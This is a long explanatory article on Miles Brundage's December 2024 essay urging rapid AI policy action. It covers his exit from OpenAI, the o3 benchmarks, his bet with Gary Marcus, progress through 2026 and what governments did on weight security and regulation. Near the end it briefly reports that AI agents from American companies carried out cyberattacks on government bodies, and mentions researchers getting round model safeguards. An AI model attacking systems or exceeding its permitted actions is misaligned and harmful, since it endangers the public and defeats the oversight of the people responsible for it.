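# Miles Brundage's essay "Time's Up for AI Policy"

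## Brundage, OpenAI and how the essay came to be written

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published the short essay *Time's Up for AI Policy* on 20 December 2024, two months after he left the AI company OpenAI. He argues that AI will almost certainly be better than people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He asks governments and companies to have far stronger rules, security and expertise in place by the end of 2025, and asks anyone able to help to start within months.

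Brundage had been working towards this subject for about twelve years. He took a PhD at Arizona State University in a programme on the human and social dimensions of science and technology, worked at the US Department of Energy, and held a postdoctoral post at Oxford. In 2018 he joined OpenAI as a research scientist on its policy team. He later became Head of Policy Research and finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people.

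By his own account, the teams Brundage led did much to shape how OpenAI released its models. They started its external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its public release. They also drove the first several system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. Their other work was research on how language models would affect society, AI agents, the regulation of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models of their time), and compute governance, which means governing AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

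### The departure

On Wednesday 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday. In a Q&A titled *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave three reasons and said it was hard to rank them.

Brundage wanted more time and more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and its output was reviewed from so many angles, that he could not write on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about people you work with every day, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI.

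That last reason is based on a distinction he had begun to draw in his final role between OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board where he thought the company fell short, and he expected to get more done on the world's readiness from outside the company.

The most quoted line of the post was Brundage's statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and nor is the world. He qualified it immediately, but the qualification was quoted less often. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute the statement, and he treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready when it mattered as a separate question. That, he wrote, would depend on safety culture, regulation, how capable the systems became and how hard it was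 to make them safe. He left the answer open, though he thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working in AI policy for the rest of his career. He also disliked the way "AGI" sounded like a yes-or-no matter. By readiness for it he meant something like being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially, which is a matter of degree.

The AGI Readiness team was broken up when Brundage left. Its economic researchers, until recently a sub-team led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members moved to different parts of the company, and some projects went to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI later disbanded that team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Brundage did not say who had decided to break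 up AGI Readiness, or whether it would have survived if he had stayed.

Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit. OpenAI offered money, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and would have no right to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might still compromise his independence or appear to. The nonprofit eventually became the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies. On 15 January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported its launch.

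### How others read it

OpenAI had lost many safety researchers that year, and reporters described Brundage's departure as one of a series. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike had left in May. The company then disbanded the Superalignment team they had led, which worked on ways to control AI much smarter than people. Leike wrote as he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In August Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained.

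In October, the Texas station NBC DFW republished a CNBC report under the headline *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. In Fortune, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) called the break-up a further sign of the company's shifting focus on safety. OpenAI had brought in senior policy people with backgrounds in government and politics, and Brundage's remit had narrowed. Meyer guessed that losing the economists to Chatterji may have been "a final straw", but noted that the post mentions nothing of the kind. Brundage had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

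Some of this goes beyond what Brundage wrote. Meyer says OpenAI placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on Brundage's research, but Brundage says only that the constraints had become too much for him. When he complained that companies cut corners on safety, he explicitly noted that he did not mean OpenAI in particular. He advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, and he praised recent additions to its board. "Safety team" is also imprecise, because AGI Readiness did policy research and gave advice, while Superalignment did technical research.

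Still, the post is diplomatic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who commented on drafts, and Brundage was weighing an offer of support from the company as he wrote. He might well have left out any grievance he had. The press could have been right about his motives, but the post doesn't provide evidence that it was.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had often worked with Brundage, called his departure the "end of an era". Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy research, left a few weeks later. She told colleagues that she could pursue the mission better elsewhere now that he was gone and the team had been dissolved, and that some of the changes of the past year had unsettled her. Her remark about those changes is better evidence of unease inside the company than anything in Brundage's own post. OpenAI said it fully supported his move and was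 excited to follow his work.

### The announcement of o3

Eight weeks after Brundage's last day at OpenAI, the company announced a model named o3. He reacted the same day, and the way such models are developed helps explain why.

A language model is a very large artificial neural network, in practice a huge collection of numbers called weights. Brundage compares the weights to knobs, and training to turning each knob slightly, again and again, as the model gets things right or wrong. The model first learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of Internet text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, style and a fair amount of reasoning. It then attempts tasks, people or other AI systems grade the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. This learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and it suits mathematics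 and programming especially well because a computer can often check the answer. Once training is over, the weights are a set of files, and anyone who has a copy, including a thief, can run the model without repeating the training.

OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning to o1, a "reasoning" model released in September 2024 that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Its successor, o3, followed three months later. Goldman (2024) recalled in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* that people in the field had spent the month before o3 wondering whether progress was slowing, because making models bigger seemed to bring smaller gains than before.

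OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, where the previous best was about 2%. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) also reported a gain of 22.8 points over o1 on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam, a contest for strong high-school students, o3 missed one question and scored 96.7%, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* (2024). Its rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces would have placed it around 175th among human contestants, according to a count that the blog thezvi relayed.

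The result that got the most attention was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for machines that rely on memorisation. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model from earlier in 2024, had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. At the higher setting, o3 produced 1,024 samples for every puzzle, and ARC Prize later put the cost at $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

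Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. He thought o3 worked because it did something new, that giving the older GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced the same result, and that further progress would therefore depend on new ideas. Brundage, by contrast, thought the ideas already existed and that companies had only begun to scale them up.

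Some of the o3 results later looked less impressive. In December, only safety and security researchers could apply to try the model from outside OpenAI. When the public version came out in April 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, measured the public version at about 10%, though the problem set had also changed by then. OpenAI also turned out to have commissioned and owned the 300 core FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had access to the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that was still in preparation, and that many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known of the arrangement. The improvement was still real, since even 10% was several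 times the earlier record and ARC Prize had run its own test. But on the day Brundage wrote, outsiders had to rely mostly on OpenAI's word for how large the improvement was.

### The essay in outline

In the essay, Brundage refers to OpenAI's announcement of o3 "today", which dates the essay to Friday 20 December 2024. Another blog had reposted it by Sunday 22 December.

Brundage opens with the forecast and concludes from it that policy decisions in the next few months will shape how such AI is governed. He writes that people who could help should do so now, rather than prepare for influence several years off. To him, o3 makes clear that "superhuman coding and math are coming much sooner than many expected". He expects superhuman legal and medical reasoning to follow, and eventually automated employees that can learn almost any job done on a computer.

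He claims no inside knowledge. He says that frontier companies' confidence doesn't come from secret insight and that "the evidence is now all in the open", but that their staff find it easier to absorb because they live with it every day. When he left OpenAI, he similarly accepted that he would lose sight of some of the latest work but thought public information was enough to justify urgency. He concedes that he has no "airtight argument" and expects the debate to continue even after superhuman AI exists. He offers a "starter kit" for what people in the industry call "feeling the AGI": keeping in mind how remarkable present systems are, recognising that nothing obvious stops them at the human level, and accepting a duty to help make the outcome good. He mostly sets aside the duty because he considers it less disputed.

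The next part explains how AI got here in terms of knobs and trial and error. Brundage links to videos and long reads, though he doesn't endorse everything in them. He urges readers to try the systems themselves on really hard questions, because he thinks that is how to get a feel for the pace of change.

Under the heading "There is no wall and there is no ceiling", Brundage says that within months, or a few years at most, he expects much more reinforcement learning, agents that operate computers, far bigger data centres and AI that does a growing share of AI research. He thinks none of this needs a major new paradigm, and he expects no shortage of ideas, chips or energy unless there is a war or a government crackdown. He soon backed this forecast in a bet with the AI critic Gary Marcus. He notes that company heads predict the same progress and that some people dismiss this as hype, and he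 replies, "please, please trust me — it's not". Here the argument relies on his standing more than he admits at the start, and a reader might reasonably ask why trust is needed if, as he says, all the evidence is public.

The essay ends with policy recommendations. Brundage puts security first, because a government that cannot control where model weights go cannot govern the technology, and then lists further requests to Congress, regulators and companies. He says he does not have a perfect blueprint. He still sees room for fundamental thinking about the period after superhuman AI arrives, but he wants the immediate steps taken by the end of 2025 at the latest, without more papers and commissions.

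## The forecast of superhuman AI within a few years

### From checkable tasks to nearly everything

Brundage's forecast starts from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced o3. With enough of it, Brundage writes, AI systems can "outperform humans at any well-defined task". The forecast also includes computer-using agents, bigger data centres and AI that helps to improve AI, and it doesn't require a new paradigm.

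Brundage argues less for his claim that ideas, chips and energy will not run out, barring a war or a crackdown. He trusted the Trump administration and Congress to prevent a possible energy shortage, but he gives no reason for expecting enough chips.

Brundage's idea of "feeling the AGI" supports the forecast mainly through its claim that AI has no obvious "human-level" ceiling. But even if there is no such ceiling, it doesn't follow that AI will pass the human level within a few years.

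The weakest step in Brundage's argument is the one from well-defined tasks to "nearly every cognitive domain". Learning by trial and error requires a grade for every attempt. Computers can grade millions of attempts at a proof or a program. Nobody can grade choices of research direction that way, because experts disagree and the results may take years. Brundage acknowledges that some tasks are easier than others to turn into reinforcement learning problems, but still concludes that "nothing doable on a computer is safe". That would follow if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks, or if AI graders became good enough to judge the rest. He mentions AI graders, but doesn't argue that they are or will be good enough.

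Some evidence on this came two years later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are not much evidence, but the essay's argument is weakest on tasks of this kind.

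Brundage can reasonably be "almost certain" without an "airtight argument", as people are about many things they cannot prove. The bigger problem is how much has to go right. Suppose the forecast needs four things: training that works beyond checkable tasks, no need for a new paradigm, a steady supply of chips and energy, and no war or crackdown. If each has a 95% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is only 81%. They aren't independent, and fast progress in one place could make up for trouble in another, so the true figure could be higher. But being "almost certain" of the forecast requires near-certainty about every step, and in December 2024 it was an open question whether the training would work beyond checkable tasks.

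### The bet with Gary Marcus

On 30 December 2024, ten days after the essay, Brundage backed his view with a bet against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI. They set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

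Four of the tasks are things ordinary adults can do:

- follow a new film, including the plot twists and the jokes
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours

Two tasks need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last four are at the limit of what the best people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

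Even if AI completes all six of the easier tasks, it must also complete at least two of the four hardest for Brundage to win. That is a higher bar than AGI in the usual sense, since most people can't write a prize-winning screenplay. It is still a fair test of the essay, because Brundage had forecast AI that exceeds people.

Marcus had been offering bets like this for years. The code and proof tasks come from one he proposed to Elon Musk, which also included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) wrote that supporters had raised the stake to $500,000 and that Musk had not responded. The bet with Brundage leaves out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

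A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. It can count a task as done even if nobody has built the system, as long as AI could do the task at modest cost. The guide for modest cost is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

The odds are some evidence of how confident Brundage was. If *p* is his chance of winning, his average result in an ordinary cash bet would be 2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*) dollars. This is zero when *p* is 20/22, or about 91%, so a person who cared only about the money would need to be at least that sure. The odds are little evidence of what Marcus believed, because he would expect to come out ahead if he thought his chance of winning was above about 9%, and the post warns readers not to infer his beliefs from them.

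But both men also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, $20,000 from Brundage and $2,000 from Marcus, so the result only decides who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar to his own, his possible loss and possible gain both shrink by half, and the break-even point stays at 91%. If he thinks the two charities are equally good, he has only his reputation at stake. The 10:1 odds are therefore weaker evidence of his confidence than the same odds in a cash bet.

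Other forecasters thought he had made a bad bet. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, an early forecast from 54 people put his chance of winning at 17%. With that chance of winning, a cash bet on these terms would lose him $16,260 on average.

At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". He couldn't say whether the number was four or zero without a ruling from the judges. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, called large language models unreliable, and said many people would agree that making models bigger was producing diminishing returns.

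According to a promotional profile titled *Gary Marcus*, Marcus has since given AI some credit, calling the programming agent Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" in April 2026. But he hasn't become an optimist, and in the autumn of 2026 he was writing posts with titles such as "Generative AI in disarray", many about the industry's finances.

### The forecast two years on

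In mathematics, Brundage's forecast came true sooner than almost anyone expected. In a survey conducted the month he published the essay, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared that forecast and many others with what had happened by October 2026.

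By then OpenAI's agents had solved one, proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Marcus had dismissed a forecast of this kind by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as "pure fantasy".

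o3 drew wide attention when it scored 25% on FrontierMath. Scores then reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected 32% by the end of 2026. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months mostly took six to 18. That is decent support for Brundage's claim that their predictions weren't hype. Todd had argued for fast progress himself, but he also lists his own wrong forecasts, and in all the large misses he had expected progress to be slower than it was.

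Results in physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average.

The computer-using agents Brundage described have improved too. On OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on an ordinary computer, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over 2025, and Epoch AI noted that the median forecaster had expected 60%.

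In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as the time to panic. He complains that people who once denied AI would do such things now say nobody ever denied it, and pick a new test. He is right that sceptics have changed their tests, but proving a theorem is about as well-defined as a task can be, so these results confirm the first step of Brundage's argument much more than the second.

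AI doing AI research could speed up every other step, but the evidence on it is harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one of OpenAI's main rivals. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, and the low end of its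 range is a fairly modest effect.

OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

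An agent that fails at an ordinary part of its maker's business three times out of four is not yet a superhuman programmer. But the same agents are clearly worth having. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day using them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such numbers discredit the benchmarks. He compares two estimates of the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. He explains the gap by saying that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, since a machine has to mark them.

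The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because the 26.7 hours was reconstructed rather than measured. Also, if more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible, no model could reach 80%. Naam's explanation still fits METR's findings on judgement, and Brundage does not address this same gap in his argument.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured progress against *AI 2027*, their scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 they estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by July about 75%. At the 65% pace, that transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, still roughly "the next few years" from December 2024. They also expect growth in computing power for training to slow, which is in tension with Brundage's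 assurance about chips.

### The ten tasks in late 2026

Thirteen months before the bet's deadline, the proof task looks closest to done. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was computer-checked, and producing a proof in that form takes much the same skill. Marcus and Brundage had also made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. AI now has to convert all 20 of 20 papers, but the papers may rely only on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or on a limited amount of further reading.

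The same result is Brundage's best candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges would have to count mathematics as science, consider the result paradigm-shifting, and accept that it was achieved with "little or no human involvement". The last condition could be difficult to establish. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The physics calculations don't help, because a person had already posed each problem.

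There is hardly any evidence about books and screenplays. A writer at Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that is now about a year old, draft an article from data. The draft looked passable but was "off" in style and accuracy, and the writer would rather have started again. Newer models may well do better, but a publishable data article is far below the standard of Pulitzer-winning work. Books and screenplays also have no correct answers to use in training.

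A model can't write reliable biographies or legal briefs if it makes things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So Marcus's complaint about hallucination still applies to one of the best models, though not equally to all of them. A system that looks up every fact and case could avoid many of these errors, and the terms of the bet allow such a system.

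OpenAI's 25% is discouraging for the task of writing bug-free code, although writing software to serve models efficiently is unusually hard. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which agents updated and sped up old scientific programs, but much of the work shifted to verifying the results. Verification is also the hard part of writing bug-free code, because every last bug has to be found.

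Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play in June 2026. That game is old and much discussed, whereas the bet requires AI to handle almost any new game within minutes or hours. None of these results directly tests AI on a new film or novel, though Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would read novels reliably before 2030.

Brundage can still win his bet if AI fails at two of the ten tasks. If it fails at the books and the screenplays, it has to complete the other eight, including writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug and making a paradigm-shifting discovery.

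## What the essay asked governments and companies to do, and what was done

The essay first asks government and industry to jointly build secure chips and data centres on a large scale. Brundage bases this request on his claim that governing AI depends on controlling model weights.

### What secure weights can achieve

The argument works well for rules about who may use a model. Suppose a law requires a company to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, so the law no longer protects anyone from that model. But "It's that simple" is too strong, because other rules still work after a theft. A company can report accidents, admit auditors and pay for the harm it causes even if a copy of its model is in Beijing.

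Six weeks later, Brundage raised a harder problem in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that anyone can download, in January 2025. Brundage responded that the United States would not have a monopoly on superhuman AI. At OpenAI he had seen other companies match each advance within a few years at most, and typically within months. They usually spent much less because they could build on published research. He concluded that there was no secret ingredient the US could protect forever.

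Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and says the gap has stayed that size for several years. If so, even perfect security only delays rivals.

Six months could still matter a great deal. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argues that a developer whose research-accelerating AI can be stolen immediately can't put safety first without being overtaken by a less careful rival. With secure weights, the developer could use some of its lead for testing. If progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, as METR estimated, a six-month lead now matters more than it did when Brundage wrote.

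The post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues, however, that better security might encourage countries to race harder, because winning is worth more if the loser can't steal the winner's model. The post presents this only as a plausible effect. The effect seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit of better security, since companies were already racing with weak security, but it is a reason to doubt that security alone makes anyone more careful.

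Brundage gave his fullest defence in March 2025 in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, which responds to people who think protecting AI from the best state hackers is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes much of their case. He agrees that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept security that halved its speed. He also agrees that companies could not require a security clearance of everyone, because many essential staff were not US citizens.

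He proposes protecting the weights and mostly giving up on protecting ideas. An employee can pass on an algorithmic trick in a sentence or two, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a few terabytes. Hardly anyone needs direct access to them, since users and even most researchers only need the model's answers. A data centre could therefore limit how fast data leaves. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to get out, which would give the defenders time to notice.

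In the full version of this plan, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights, equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in. The plan aims to make stealing a model cost more than building one. Brundage admits that a rival can also "distil" a model by training a new one on its answers, but he expects the copy won't be good enough in some cases.

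This argument is better and more modest than the one in the essay. Brundage says that some models will need investment in security, and he is happy for others to be open. The argument doesn't show that governing AI depends on security.

### What was built

By the essay's deadline, the large public-private partnership Brundage wanted did not exist. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies, but only as a recommendation. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, is one of the main components of weight security, but Brundage wrote in March 2025 that the available versions could not yet handle full-size commercial models.

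Companies did more on their own. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights of its most capable models, much as Brundage had suggested. It did not claim that its new protections would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. RAND, a research organisation, published a scale of five security levels in 2024. Only the fifth is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. AI Lab Watch found that companies' published plans for powerful AI reached only level three or four. It added that a company can't switch to level five on the day it needs to.

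Meanwhile, companies built ordinary data centres extremely fast. At the end of 2025, Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Dice in the Air* that no data centre yet used a gigawatt of power, but that American companies would have nearly half a dozen that did by the end of 2026.

The US government has also tried to control weights by law. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes a Biden administration rule from January 2025 that banned exports of closed weights to US adversaries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round their safeguards. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first time the US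 had applied export controls directly to model weights, which is true only in practice, given the earlier rule.

An export licence governs what a company does with its own model, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing the model. It can also hurt friendly countries. According to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026), a British parliamentary committee took the American restrictions as evidence that even allies could cut the UK off from technology.

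### The other requests

Brundage set a deadline of the end of 2025 for four of the requests below: regulation, government expertise, company safety and military talks. He set no deadline for the other three.

| Request | State at the end of 2025 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI regulation in the US | No federal law. California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, but neither was in force | Still no federal law, though Congress has several proposals. California's law is in force |
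| Many more AI experts with security clearance in government | No dramatic increase. In December the government announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists | Unclear |
| Substantial funding for the US AI Safety Institute and BIS | BIS still had $191 million a year. The institute had a new name, CAISI, and a narrower mission | A January 2026 spending law gave BIS $235 million and CAISI up to $10 million |
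| Use of the December 2024 bipartisan House report | No major law based on it | One of its two lead authors is sponsoring a frontier AI bill |
| A well-designed EU Code of Practice | Final version out since July. Most leading Western developers had signed, but Meta had refused | The European Commission has had power to enforce the duties behind it since August |
| Dramatically better safety culture at companies | More published safety policies, but security plans below the top level | AI agents from leading companies have attacked government systems |
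| Significant progress in talks on military AI | No agreed rules between the US and China | In February, 35 of 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a declaration. The US and China did not |

The US government had very little AI expertise to begin with. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, Brundage counted only about 10 research scientists at the US AI Safety Institute, which he called the government's "AI brain" and wanted to advise other departments. The Tech Force recruits mainly people early in their careers for two years at a time, whereas he wanted specialists with security clearances.

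The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) got a 23% budget increase. Brundage wanted a stronger BIS to keep advanced chips out of China, and his argument that American model weights are worth protecting assumed that Washington would not relax those export controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese customers, which would reduce what the extra enforcement money can achieve.

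The House report, which made 89 recommendations, came out three days before the essay. It advised Congress to regulate AI step by step and sector by sector, which is somewhat at odds with the essay's demand for comprehensive regulation within a year. Brundage asked only that Congress not forget the report.

Safety culture is hard to measure from outside a company. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) describes reports that AI agents made by American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. These incidents are worrying, but they are imperfect evidence about safety culture, because more capable agents can do more damage even if the company that made them has become more careful. Still, they don't suggest the dramatic improvement Brundage asked for.

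The same article mentions a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have led to war. Brundage wanted basic military rules with China to prevent this kind of escalation, which neither side intends.

### Comprehensive regulation in the United States

The essay never says what "comprehensive AI regulation" would contain. The best guide is his post on the Trump administration, which proposes a federal safety law with four main elements:

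- it would override the growing patchwork of state laws
- it would clarify who is liable when AI causes harm
- it would give the government a firm legal basis for collecting information about large data centres and the most computing-intensive models
- it would let agencies hire AI experts faster and pay them more

The post describes its list as exploratory and doesn't endorse every idea on it. It was also written to appeal to Republicans, presenting clear rules as good for business and quoting Trump's description of AI's dangers as "scary".

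The first of the essay's four milestones was the new administration's first acts. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as Brundage had expected. The order had begun to require companies to tell the government about very large training runs and data centres. In the essay, Brundage said he wanted Congress to put that kind of reporting into law, but the revocation removed the main legal basis for it. Three days later, Trump ordered his staff to write what became the AI Action Plan.

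The new Congress, the second milestone, spent much of its first year on overriding state AI laws, without the federal safety rules Brundage had proposed alongside this. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters of federal preemption then tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order in which he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law.

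Ball, who favours a federal standard, thought the attempts might have backfired because they had brought together groups with little in common, including copyright holders, child-safety campaigners, opponents of data centres and AI safety organisations. He worried that this coalition would oppose any federal law that overrides state laws. If he is right, the 2025 campaign made the bargain Brundage had proposed harder to reach.

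States went ahead with their own laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the essay's deadline. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The plan must say how the company protects unreleased model weights, but the law doesn't require a particular level of security.

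Under SB 53, developers must publish a summary of a new model's risk assessment when they release it. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a year after Brundage published the essay. Lawmakers had agreed to bring it close to California's law, which meant dropping a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

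Both laws require companies to disclose what they do, but neither requires an independent audit, and a company can largely comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The laws give two state governments a version of the information-gathering Brundage wanted, but they do not address federal hiring.

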